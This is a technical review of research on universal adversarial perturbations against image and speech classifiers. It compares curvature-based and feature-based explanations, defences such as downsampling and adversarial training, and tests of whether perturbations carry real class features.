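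They plotted one curve per image, showing how a class score changes with the amount of the pattern. The curves had nearly the same shape for most images and differed mainly in height. If s is the image's component along the direction, the score of class c is therefore roughly a sum of two separate parts:

z_c(x) ≈ G(s) + H(everything else in the image)

This explains why a universal pattern can work. If the effect of changing s does not depend on the rest of the image, a pattern that raises the frog score of one image raises the frog score of every image by a similar amount. It also explains why untargeted UAPs have dominant labels, since each direction favours a particular class.

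The curves do not fit the linear account in one respect. In a linear classifier, reversing the sign of a pattern reverses its effect, but here adding and subtracting the pattern both push images towards the same class. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this happens because photographs of one class can have opposite contrast. A network that recognises both a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky must respond to a pattern and to its negative. They add that MNIST networks may behave differently, because the handwritten digits in MNIST always have the same contrast.

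The symmetry also helps to explain how gradients can reveal curved directions, even though a small step from the boundary along one of them hardly changes the scores. If G(s) is about ½λs², its slope is λs, which is zero only where s is zero. The slope is therefore nonzero for an image that already contains some of the pattern, and it is steepest for the directions with the largest curvature. An attack that follows gradients will therefore find many of the same directions as an analysis of curvature.

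The perturbations in these plots can be large, with ℓ2 norms of up to 1,000 or 1,500 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the reported ImageNet image norms suggest, a CIFAR-10 pattern with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 443. The curves show which class a direction pushes images towards, but the most dramatic label changes may need larger perturbations than a usual UAP budget allows.

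### Classifying with only some of the directions

Jetley and colleagues next tested whether ordinary classification depends on these directions. They took the d most curved directions for each class, pooled them across classes and made them perpendicular to one another. They then projected every image onto the subspace spanned by these directions, which keeps the image's components along them and removes the rest, and had the unmodified network classify the projected images. They repeated this for increasing values of d, and did the same with the flattest directions.

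Accuracy rose quickly with the most curved directions, and in many cases a relatively small number of them brought it close to its final level. It stayed far lower with the flattest directions until the subspace included most of image space. Positively and negatively curved directions worked about equally well. Training and test accuracy were also nearly the same over the most curved directions, and overfitting appeared only once the subspace included flatter ones. The curved directions therefore meet the definition of legitimate features, because they help the network label images outside its training set.

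This result follows partly from how the researchers chose the directions. The class scores barely respond to flat directions, so removing them should leave most predictions unchanged. But this way of choosing directions doesn't guarantee that a limited, fixed set will work for thousands of different photographs, or that the resulting predictions will be correct on new ones.

The low accuracy on images made only of flat directions is harder to interpret, because such images look unlike anything in the training data. They may contain no useful information, or the network may never have learned to use the information they contain.

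Jetley and colleagues then obtained similar results without computing curvature. They calculated a DeepFool perturbation for each image, stacked the perturbations as rows of a matrix and computed its singular vectors, ordered by how much of the perturbations' total squared length lies along each. Projecting images onto the leading singular vectors preserved accuracy much as projecting onto the most curved directions had, while the trailing ones behaved like the flat directions. Directions derived entirely from attacks were therefore enough to classify ordinary images.

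This method also let Jetley and colleagues study AlexNet on ImageNet, though memory limits forced them to shrink the perturbations to 100 or 120 pixels on a side. Accuracy then levelled off at 49.37% and 51.31%, the same as when they gave the network images resized to those dimensions.

### How much of an attack lies in these directions?

If networks classify with the directions that attacks exploit, most of an adversarial perturbation should lie in the subspaces that preserve accuracy. Jetley and colleagues projected three kinds of perturbation onto the curved and flat subspaces and measured the share of the ℓ2 norm that remained: DeepFool perturbations, UAPs from the original method, and perturbations from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. The shares followed the accuracy curves closely, so subspaces that were more useful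 for classification also contained more of the perturbations. There is less evidence for UAPs than for the other two, because the UAP curves come from a single pattern per network, while the DeepFool and FGSM curves are averages over many images.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) used 100 training images to find 200 directions, in a 3,072-dimensional input space, along which the decision boundary is curved near many CIFAR-10 images. Per-image adversarial perturbations had 64% of their norm in the subspace spanned by these directions for LeNet and 60% for NiN. Random noise had 25%, as expected from the number of dimensions (√(200/3,072) ≈ 0.25). LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than to noise outside it.

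In the same measurements, natural images varied relatively little along the directions that attacks exploit. The difference between two randomly chosen images had only 10% of its norm in the subspace for LeNet and 9% for NiN, a smaller share than for random noise. This seems to count against the direction claim, but a feature can be very useful even if it makes up a small part of the difference between images. In the linear example with 10,000 weak features, the average difference between the two classes has a length of 6, while two inputs from opposite classes are typically about 141 apart. Only about 4% of that distance comes from the useful signal, yet the classifier is 99.87% accurate. The low share in real images fits the idea that networks amplify weak but informative signals, although it doesn't prove that the signals are informative.

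Jetley and colleagues also confined DeepFool to a subspace by projecting the gradients it uses onto the chosen directions at every step. DeepFool could change the label with small perturbations in the subspace of leading singular vectors, but it needed much larger ones in a subspace of trailing vectors with the same number of dimensions. This is a stronger test than measuring where existing perturbations lie, because it makes the attack search for perturbations in other directions.

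They also point out that as a subspace grows, it contains more of each image and the perturbation needed to change the label gets smaller. Some of this is inevitable, because adding a direction to a subspace never reduces how much of the image it contains and gives an optimal attacker one more option. The comparison between leading and trailing directions doesn't have this problem.

### Later evidence that vulnerability follows the data

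If attacks exploit features of the data, changing where the useful information lies should change where the network is vulnerable. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) by measuring margins. An image's margin in a subspace is the length of the shortest perturbation within that subspace that changes the network's prediction.

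The first experiment used synthetic data in 100 dimensions, where only one direction carried information about the label. After training, the network's median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. The network's decision boundary cut across the informative direction, and the network was nearly insensitive to changes in the others.

Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative for photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high ones. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result, the margins largely swapped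 too, though not exactly. The architecture had not changed, so it could not alone explain where the networks were vulnerable. The test was less informative for CIFAR-10, where margins were already similar across all frequencies before the swap.

These margins are for per-image perturbations. If they are large, they also rule out small UAPs. Small margins do not guarantee that a UAP exists, however, because the nearest boundary might lie in a different direction for each image.

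Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundary curvature in two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using a method that corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. For each of 100 test images, they searched for a series of perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close to the image as possible. The boundary curved more strongly within these adversarial subspaces than within random ones. It also stayed close to the image throughout large subspaces, not just along a few isolated directions. This confirms the link between curvature and vulnerability in a newer type of network than Jetley and colleagues studied. But Paiton and colleagues built a separate subspace for each image, so their results do not show that different images share vulnerable directions, as a UAP requires.

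*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), which had a different aim, identified without using any adversarial examples the input directions to which a model responds most strongly. These directions spanned a seven-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional input. Removing this subspace from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two-thirds of their effect, whereas removing a random seven-dimensional subspace had almost no effect. This evidence avoids the circularity of deriving the directions from attacks, because they came from the model's ordinary responses.

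Evidence from larger models is more indirect. *T-VSS* (2026) compared the features that a vision-language model computes for each of 50,000 ImageNet images and 63 randomly altered versions of it. A few directions captured most of the variation between versions for both clean and attacked images, and the variation was more concentrated under attack. However, these are directions in the model's internal features, and the attacks were computed separately for each image.

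### Downsampling as a defence

Jetley and colleagues argued that because a network's accuracy depends on the same directions that make it vulnerable, any defence that discards these directions must reduce accuracy. They also predicted that the network would remain vulnerable along whatever directions it still used. To illustrate this, they removed fine detail from images by shrinking them and enlarging them back to 227 pixels on a side before AlexNet classified them. They tested 2,000 ImageNet images with DeepFool perturbations computed for the network without resizing, scaled by factors of up to ten.

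| Images reduced to | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, original perturbation | Twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 pixels | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

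Reducing images to 100 pixels lowers accuracy by 9.65 points and DeepFool's fooling rate from 100% to 41.65%. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, so almost any change to the network or the image can make it fail. Perturbations ten times as large raise the fooling rate to 88.30%, and they are still only about 1.5% of the average image's norm. An attacker who knows about the resizing can do better by designing the perturbation for the resized network, which Jetley and colleagues report is as effective as the original attack.

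The lowest fooling rates in the table probably overstate the attack's success. An image counts as fooled if its prediction differs from the one for the original image, so the rates appear to include changes caused by resizing alone. This would explain why the fooling rate for the unscaled perturbations rises as the images shrink, from 32.75% at 200 pixels to 41.65% at 100.

The number of input dimensions may also affect robustness. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension increases. Reducing images to 100 pixels per side cuts the effective dimension from about 155,000 to 30,000, so part of any gain in robustness could come from having fewer dimensions to attack rather than from losing particular features.

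The test has two weaknesses as evidence that robustness reduces accuracy. It used only per-image perturbations, so it did not measure resistance to UAPs. The resized network also lost almost ten points of accuracy while remaining easy to fool, which is a good reason to distrust downsampling as a defence but little evidence of how accurate a robust network would be.

### Suppressing a direction and relearning its use

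Jetley and colleagues published their paper at NeurIPS, where one of the three reviewers asked how their framework accounts for earlier defences that reportedly increased robustness with a negligible loss of accuracy. Such defences should not be possible if the same directions are responsible for both accuracy and vulnerability. Another reviewer praised the projection experiments but objected that the paper does not explain what causes the conflict or whether it can be solved. The third found several arguments not rigorous enough and many terms undefined, and pointed out that adversarial directions are the discriminative ones in a linear classifier.

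The published text mentions adversarial training among earlier work, but its main experiments are on ordinary networks, so it doesn't answer the question about defences. All of its measurements are compatible with a robust and accurate network that has learned to respond differently to the same directions.

Suppose an image's component along some direction is about +10 for frogs and −10 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1, and the network adds this number to the frog score. An attacker who adds 4 along the direction raises the frog score of every image by 4, which changes the label of any image whose frog score was less than 4 below the highest score. Suppressing the direction would stop this attack but also discard an almost perfect feature. A retrained network could instead add +10 to the frog score when the component is positive and −10 when it is negative. The attack moves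 a typical non-frog from −10 to −6, so its frog score would not change, and the network would still separate frogs from everything else.

This works only because the gap between the classes is large relative to the attack. If the typical values were +1 and −1, an attack of size 4 would move other images to about +3, beyond almost all frog images. No response to this one direction could then be both accurate and robust, and the network would have to rely on other features. The experiments of Jetley and colleagues cannot show which case is more common, because they change the images but not how the network responds to them.

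Jetley and colleagues seem to have been aware of this limit. In the conference version of their paper, they write that "the issue is in the net's response to the features" and not in the feature space itself, but they still state without qualification that suppressing the response cannot preserve full accuracy. Another version makes an exception for a more fundamental re-engineering of the network's architecture or training. Adversarial training falls under this exception because it changes how the network is trained. The claim in that version therefore applies to filters and similar modifications of a finished network, and leaves open what a differently trained network could do.

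### What changes after retraining

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared the two situations directly, although they were studying decision boundaries rather than testing this claim. They removed high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images by keeping only the lowest-frequency 16 × 16 block of the 32 × 32 grid of frequency components, a quarter of the total. They tested ordinary networks on these filtered images, then trained new networks of the same types on filtered images only.

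| Network | Ordinary training, original images | Ordinary training, filtered images | Filtered training, filtered images | Filtered training, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 84.81% | 85.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 84.77% | 85.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 88.51% | 89.67% |

Filtering the images lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy by 28 to 66 percentage points. Networks trained on filtered images scored only 3 to 5 points below their ordinary counterparts on the original images, so most of the information that the ordinary networks seemed to need was replaceable. DenseNet-121 scored 27.45% mainly because the filtered images lacked fine patterns it had learned to use.

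Training DenseNet-121 from scratch on filtered images also made it insensitive to high frequencies, with large margins there even when the researchers tested it on the original images. When they instead trained an ordinary DenseNet-121 for a few more epochs on filtered images, its high-frequency margins grew in the same way and its accuracy fell 2.2 points to 90.79%.

MNIST gives an even clearer case of redundant features. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 99.53% accuracy on the original digits but only 15.73% on digits with the low frequencies removed. A ResNet-18 trained on only the high frequencies reached 98.71% on such images. The ordinary network had relied almost entirely on low-frequency features, although the high-frequency features were nearly as good.

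Another experiment confirmed that the high-frequency features in CIFAR-10 are legitimate and that networks stop using them when the training data lacks them. A DenseNet-121 trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency images classified 57.29% of the high-frequency test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. After further training on low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on high-frequency images fell to 10.01%, and its boundaries in the high-frequency directions disappeared. Training on the mixture again raised the accuracy to 59.11%.

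These results weaken the inference that a network needs a direction if it uses that direction. They don't show that a network can become robust by giving up 3 to 5 points of accuracy, because the retrained networks resisted high-frequency perturbations but an attacker could still use low-frequency ones. The retrained networks also lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that some of the high-frequency information had no adequate substitute.

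Another synthetic dataset shows that a network may rely on the less robust of two features. The classes were 2ε apart along one simple direction and alternated along another in a regular pattern with a spacing of 10. A boundary based on the alternating pattern could stay 5 units from every example, while one based on the simple direction could stay only ε away. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern. Once ε exceeded 0.5, it switched abruptly to the simple direction, even though the margin there was still far smaller. Both solutions classified the test data perfectly, so using the alternating pattern would not have reduced accuracy on this data.

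Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only a few training examples. They took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarially perturbed versions that kept the correct labels, and trained it further. Accuracy stayed at 90%, and the decision boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations. But the boundary hardly moved around 1,000 other images, so the improvement did not generalise.

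Full adversarial training did increase margins for new images, but it reduced clean accuracy much more. With per-image perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.03% to 82.90% for DenseNet-121, from 90.05% to 82.20% for ResNet-18 and from 89.39% to 73.76% for VGG-19. On ImageNet, with norms up to 3, ResNet-50 fell from 76.15% to 57.90%. The training perturbations were mostly low-frequency, yet the margins grew most in the high frequencies, and the CIFAR-10 networks stopped using some high-frequency features. Removing all the high frequencies lowered accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, so losing these features cannot explain the whole CIFAR-10 decline of 8 to 16 points.

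Paiton and colleagues likewise found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, most noticeably in the subspaces where attacks are easiest. Training can therefore change how vulnerable a network is along particular directions, even when the data and the architecture stay the same. The figures from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that training a network to resist a different perturbation for every image can reduce its accuracy. Universal adversarial training only requires the network to resist a single shared pattern, which is an easier task and could reduce accuracy less.

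## Does a universal perturbation carry class features of its own?

Jetley and colleagues studied how a network responds when an image moves along particular directions. Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether a UAP carries class features by giving the network the UAP without an image. They found that the logits for a UAP added to a photograph closely resemble the logits for the UAP alone, so they describe photographs as noise to the UAP. Later experiments confirm that strong UAPs can dominate a network's output, but this does not show that UAPs contain features that identify a class in ordinary photographs.

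### Correlating three lists of logits

Let a be a photograph, b a perturbation and c = a + b their sum. Zhang and colleagues feed each of the three to the network separately and record the logits L_a, L_b and L_c, which are lists of 1,000 numbers for an ImageNet network. They then compare L_c with each of the other two, using the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. A value near 1 means the two lists rise and fall together across the classes, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. If L_b correlates with L_c more strongly than L_a does, Zhang and colleagues call b the dominant input.

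They first checked the method on pairs of photographs. For one pair, the correlations with the sum were 0.88 and 0.19, and VGG19 gave the sum the same label as the first photograph, "wood rabbit". They then tested 1,000 random pairs. In 445 of them, the sum received the label of one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. The average correlations in this group were 0.74 and 0.27. In the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a third label, and the average correlations were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33. The method therefore usually identifies which photograph's label the sum receives when it receives one of the two, but an input can correlate quite strongly with the sum without determining its label.

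In a linear classifier without constant terms, the logits add, so L_c = L_a + L_b, and the input whose logits vary more across classes always has the higher correlation with L_c. A UAP built from the weights of such a classifier would be assigned to the target class even without an image. The direction claim and the content claim therefore coincide in the linear case, and the test is informative only because the logits of deep networks need not add in this way.

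### Noise, UAPs and per-image perturbations

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1. The logits of the original and noisy photographs still had a correlation of 0.91. This noise was much larger than the paper's UAPs, whose budget was about 0.04 on the same scale.

When a UAP targeting the class "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the logits for the sum had almost no correlation with the photograph's logits but a high correlation with the UAP's. An untargeted UAP also dominated the photograph, though less strongly. With per-image perturbations, the photograph's logits remained dominant even though the network gave the wrong label.

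The main paper shows these results for one photograph, one network and one target class. *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) adds three photographs, each on a different network. Each cell in the table gives the photograph's correlation with the sum, followed by the added pattern's correlation with the sum.

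| Added pattern | Lorikeet, VGG19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Targeted UAP | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Untargeted UAP | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted per-image perturbation | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Untargeted per-image perturbation | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

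The targeted UAPs made the networks choose the target class with at least 99.99% confidence. With the untargeted UAPs, the top predicted class had a probability of only 6% to 16%, so these patterns erased the evidence for the right class without providing strong evidence for another.

The AlexNet results also suggest that the second number can be misleading. Plain noise left the label unchanged but still has a correlation of 0.56, only slightly below the untargeted UAP's 0.62. The logits for the water tower and for the noise have correlations of 0.92 and 0.56 with the logits for their sum, which is possible only if they have a correlation of at least 0.19 with each other. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the logits of two independent inputs are uncorrelated. AlexNet may give some classes higher logits whatever the input, which would make any added pattern look more influential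 than it is.

The correlations are high for photographs with untargeted per-image perturbations because the network's new labels were for classes that resemble the originals. It relabelled the lorikeet as a macaw, the space shuttle as an airliner and the water tower as a beacon, so the label could change while most logits stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a per-image perturbation forms features only in combination with its image. They acknowledge that this breaks their assumption that the image and the perturbation are independent.

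### Making UAPs from unrelated photographs

If photographs are only noise to a UAP, an attacker should not need the network's own training data to compute one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with proxy images from three other collections: COCO and VOC, which contain everyday objects, and Places365, which contains scenes. They computed each targeted UAP by gradient steps on batches of 32 images, with a budget of ε = 10 in the ℓ∞ norm and the loss

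L = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ), −κ )

where z_i is the logit of class i and t is the target class. The loss falls as the target class pulls ahead of its closest rival, until its lead reaches κ = 10. After that, the image no longer affects the UAP, so a few easy images cannot dominate the result. Zhang and colleagues also ignored the gradient of the rival's logit, because they wanted the UAP to add evidence for the target class instead of suppressing other classes.

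These are the attack success rates on ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes:

| Images used to compute the UAP | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

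The proxy images worked almost as well as the training data, and the supplement reports similar results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Some individual classes were exceptions. On VGG19, a UAP targeting the class "fig" succeeded on 74.4% of images when computed from ImageNet but only 24.3% when computed from Places365.

The UAPs from proxy images also compared well with earlier attacks that used the training data. For three target classes on Inception-V3, Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), which trains a second network to produce the UAP, had success rates of 74.1%, 63.6% and 61.8%, while UAPs computed from COCO reached 77.5%, 64.2% and 68.9%. They also fooled VGG16 (92.2% against 78.3%) and VGG19 (91.6% against 77.8%) more often than the original DeepFool-based UAPs did, but fooled AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 slightly less often.

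These results show that the images need not contain the network's classes, but they still need to look like photographs. When Zhang and colleagues computed a sea lion UAP for VGG19 on a plain white background, the network labelled the pattern alone as a sea lion, but the success rate on photographs was only 0.1%. With Gaussian noise as the background, VGG19 labelled the pattern alone as a zebra, and the success rate on photographs was 0.0%. If photographs acted like random noise, this UAP should have worked on them. The source of the photographs also matters when there are few of them. On VGG16, ten ImageNet images gave a success rate of 66.0%, while ten images from Places365 gave only 0.7%. With 1,000 images, the two sources worked equally well.

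Transfer between networks is a harder test of the content claim. If a UAP contains features that identify sea lions, other networks trained on the same photographs should respond to at least some of them. Zhang and colleagues computed sea lion UAPs for five networks and tried each on the other four. The UAP for VGG19 made the similar VGG16 label 44.5% of images as sea lions, and the reverse transfer achieved 13.7%. In every other case the rate was below 2%, although the same UAPs still changed 35% to 60% of labels. Most of what made these UAPs look like sea lions was specific to one network or to similar networks, though other networks might recognise sea lions by different features or need a stronger pattern.

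### How this differs from the curvature account

Jetley and colleagues argue that a UAP behaves like a feature because it moves images along a sharply curved direction. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the UAP itself contains a feature, which the network detects regardless of the image it is added to.

Zhang and colleagues present the proxy results as evidence that attackers do not need to exploit curvature. They cite earlier measurements in which the original DeepFool-based algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on only 28.2% of images when given proxy data. Their own method reached 76.8% with COCO. This shows that their algorithm works better with proxy data, but it does not show that its UAPs avoid curved directions, which gradient-based attacks tend to find anyway.

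The two accounts are compatible if the network also treats a strongly curved direction as class evidence. Subtracting a UAP from images would help to tell the accounts apart, but Zhang and colleagues only added their UAPs. Subtracting along a curved direction should push images towards the same class as adding does, whereas subtracting an ordinary linear feature should remove evidence for that class.

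### Why untargeted UAPs favour a few classes

An attacker who computes an untargeted UAP does not choose a class, so if the model still consistently favored one, that would support the content claim. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such dominant labels in GoogLeNet. They drew a graph with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received under the UAP. The graph fell into separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in each group pointed to a single label.

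Newer algorithms can produce a much stronger preference. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) presents an untargeted UAP for VGG16 that changed 97.4% of labels and made the network classify 90.1% of all images as "brain coral". The network's logits for the UAP alone ranked the classes in almost the same order as its average logits for the attacked validation images. In a test of 100 images, the network's response to an attacked image resembled its response to the original image in the first few layers, but its response to the UAP in most later layers.

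In the 2021 experiments, random noise that changed 42.7% of labels left only 50 of 50,000 images classified as brain coral. The dominant label also changed when the researchers computed the UAP from images of a different class. Both results count against the guess by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that labels are dominant because they occupy large regions of image space. If region size were the only cause, noise should also send many images to brain coral, and it would be surprising for the dominant label to depend on which images were used to compute the UAP.

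Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found dominant classes in speech recognition too. They trained a network to sort one-second recordings into 12 classes, such as "left", "stop" and "unknown", and computed ten untargeted UAPs with a variant of the original algorithm. "Left", "unknown" or both were dominant for nine of the ten. When they prevented the algorithm from moving recordings towards "left", "unknown" dominated nine of ten new UAPs. When they excluded both classes, "up" dominated seven, while the average fooling rate fell only from 37.9% to 33.8%. UAPs for this network therefore tend to push recordings towards certain classes, but they can fool it almost as often when those classes are excluded.

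They also tested the size of the regions by classifying a million random inputs. The network labelled every one "silence", which was never a dominant class. This is weak evidence about the regions near real recordings, because random inputs sound nothing like speech.

Vadillo and colleagues next computed, without using any recordings, small patterns that the network confidently assigns to a chosen class when given no other input. Added to recordings, these patterns had average fooling rates from 16.9% for "yes" to 32.6% for "left", not far below those of the ordinary UAPs. Between 83% and 96% of the changed labels went to the chosen class. In this network, a pattern that resembles a class on its own therefore also acts as a UAP, unlike the sea lion pattern that Zhang and colleagues computed on a white background. One possible reason is that speech recordings contain quiet stretches, where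 the pattern has little to compete with.

Vadillo and colleagues suggest that a class becomes dominant when the network is especially sensitive to the patterns it associates with that class. This fits their results, but they infer the sensitivity from how well such patterns fool the network, so the sensitivity does not independently explain why the class dominates.

A UAP can also work without a strongly dominant class. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on VGG19 by the share of attacked images that the model assigned to the most common predicted class.

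| Method | Fooling rate on VGG19 | Share of images in the most common class |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepFool-based UAP | 77.8% | 15.7% |
| GAP | 80.1% | 8.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | 97.5% | 92.9% |

Ye and colleagues designed their method to make the network's output depend on the pattern alone, so the high share in the last row is expected. The first two rows fit less well with the claim that UAPs in general carry class features. These UAPs changed about four in five labels, but no single class received more than 16% of the images. They may combine features of many classes or work mainly by disrupting the features of the original image.

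The dominant class can also depend on the images used to compute the pattern. Ye and colleagues found that for VGG16 the dominant class was "sock" when the pattern was computed from ImageNet images, "church" with COCO and "brain coral" with artificially generated images. There are therefore several classes that a small pattern can make the network predict for most photographs.

### Does dominating the logits make a pattern a legitimate feature?

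Benz, Zhang and colleagues word their claim most strongly in the workshop version of their 2020 paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, where they write that UAPs "behave like features" and, in places, that they are features. In the conference version, they write that UAPs contain features. The experiments best support the claim that UAPs behave like features.

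To establish that a sea lion UAP contains a legitimate feature, researchers would have to show that something in the pattern is more common in photographs of sea lions than in other photographs. The logit correlations measure only how strongly a network responds to a pattern, and that response could come from a real regularity in the data or from a flaw in the network's weights. The proxy results cannot distinguish these explanations either, because a pattern that exploits a flaw could also work on photographs from any collection.

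When the perturbation is fed in alone, the input is a faint texture unlike anything in the training data, but the classifier must still assign it to one of its classes. A high logit for "sea lion" therefore need not mean that the network has detected the features it uses to recognise real sea lions. Zhang and colleagues report that sea lion-like shapes are visible in the patterns on close inspection, and the supplement shows recognisable class patterns for most of the other targets. This suggests that the UAPs contain some of what the network learned about these classes, although such shapes are easier to see when one knows the target.

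Ye and colleagues provide better evidence of a link to natural classes. They froze the convolutional layers of VGG19 and retrained only its final layers on CIFAR-10, where it reached 87.0% accuracy. When they attacked the retrained network with a pattern that the original network had labelled an iguana, it classified 99.99% of the attacked images as frogs, arguably the closest of the ten classes to an iguana. The new layers had learned only from ordinary photographs, so the pattern must have activated internal features that these layers associated with frogs. But this result comes from a single pattern, which may activate those features far more strongly than any photograph does.

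Some images also resist UAPs systematically, so images are not interchangeable noise. A photograph of a pineapple kept its label under both a targeted and an untargeted UAP, and its logits had correlations of 0.85 and 0.96, respectively, with those of the attacked images. In the 2021 experiments, two separately computed UAPs for VGG16 failed on 1,282 and 1,307 of 50,000 images. Both failed on 1,028 of the same images, compared with about 34 if the failures were independent. VGG16 and ResNet-152 had 1,035 resistant images in common, about eight times as many as expected by chance. Some photographs evidently contain features strong enough to compete with a UAP.

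A pattern that wasn't fitted to any class or network can still fool networks on most images. Zhang and colleagues added a plain checkerboard to ImageNet images with a budget of ε = 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, about 2.5 times the usual one. Average accuracy across eight networks fell to 25.3%, compared with 67.3% under random noise of the same size. VGG-19's accuracy fell to 3.1%. The checkerboard may resemble some class, but its success shows that a universal pattern need not come from a search for class features.

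The logit test also conflicts with a more direct test of legitimate features. UAPs look like features in the logit correlations, while per-image perturbations look like noise. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn the real task from per-image perturbations, and Park and colleagues found much less of this generalisable signal in UAPs. The perturbations that most dominate the logits therefore don't contain the most useful information about the classes.

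## Can a model learn the real task from universal perturbations alone?

A model can learn the real task from universal perturbations alone, but only to a small extent. Park and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels matched only the UAPs added to them. These networks classified 23% to 27% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Networks trained the same way on per-image perturbations reached 64% to 79%. UAPs therefore carry some legitimate features, but apparently far fewer than per-image perturbations do. The size of the difference is uncertain, because a network can fit such training data by learning to recognise the added patterns, whether or not they resemble anything in photographs.

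### The relabelling test

Ilyas and colleagues designed the test to find out whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the real task:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a class t at random and compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier predict t.
3. Add the perturbation to the image and change the image's label to t.
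4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their true labels.

A dog relabelled as a plane still looks like a dog, so the new training set looks full of mistakes to a person. Because t is random, the visible dog is unrelated to the label, and only the perturbation predicts it. If the perturbations exploit quirks of the first network's weights, the new network will learn these quirks, which are useless on ordinary photographs. It can do better than guessing on those photographs only if the perturbations contain something also found in real images of class t.

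The new networks scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. Ordinary training gave 95.3% and 96.6%. In a harder version of the test, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the random labels with a fixed rule, such as labeling each class as the next one on the list. Every dog then gets the same wrong label, so a network that learns from the visible content will misclassify ordinary dogs. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

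Two studies from 2026, both using per-image perturbations, obtained similar results. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues measured 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version on five collections of medical images. Their new networks reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where chance accuracy is 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where it is 50%.

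Eric Wallace objects that the new network may only be copying the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the test also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. The new network may well be copying features, but copied features only help on new photographs if they are useful there, which is what the test is meant to establish.

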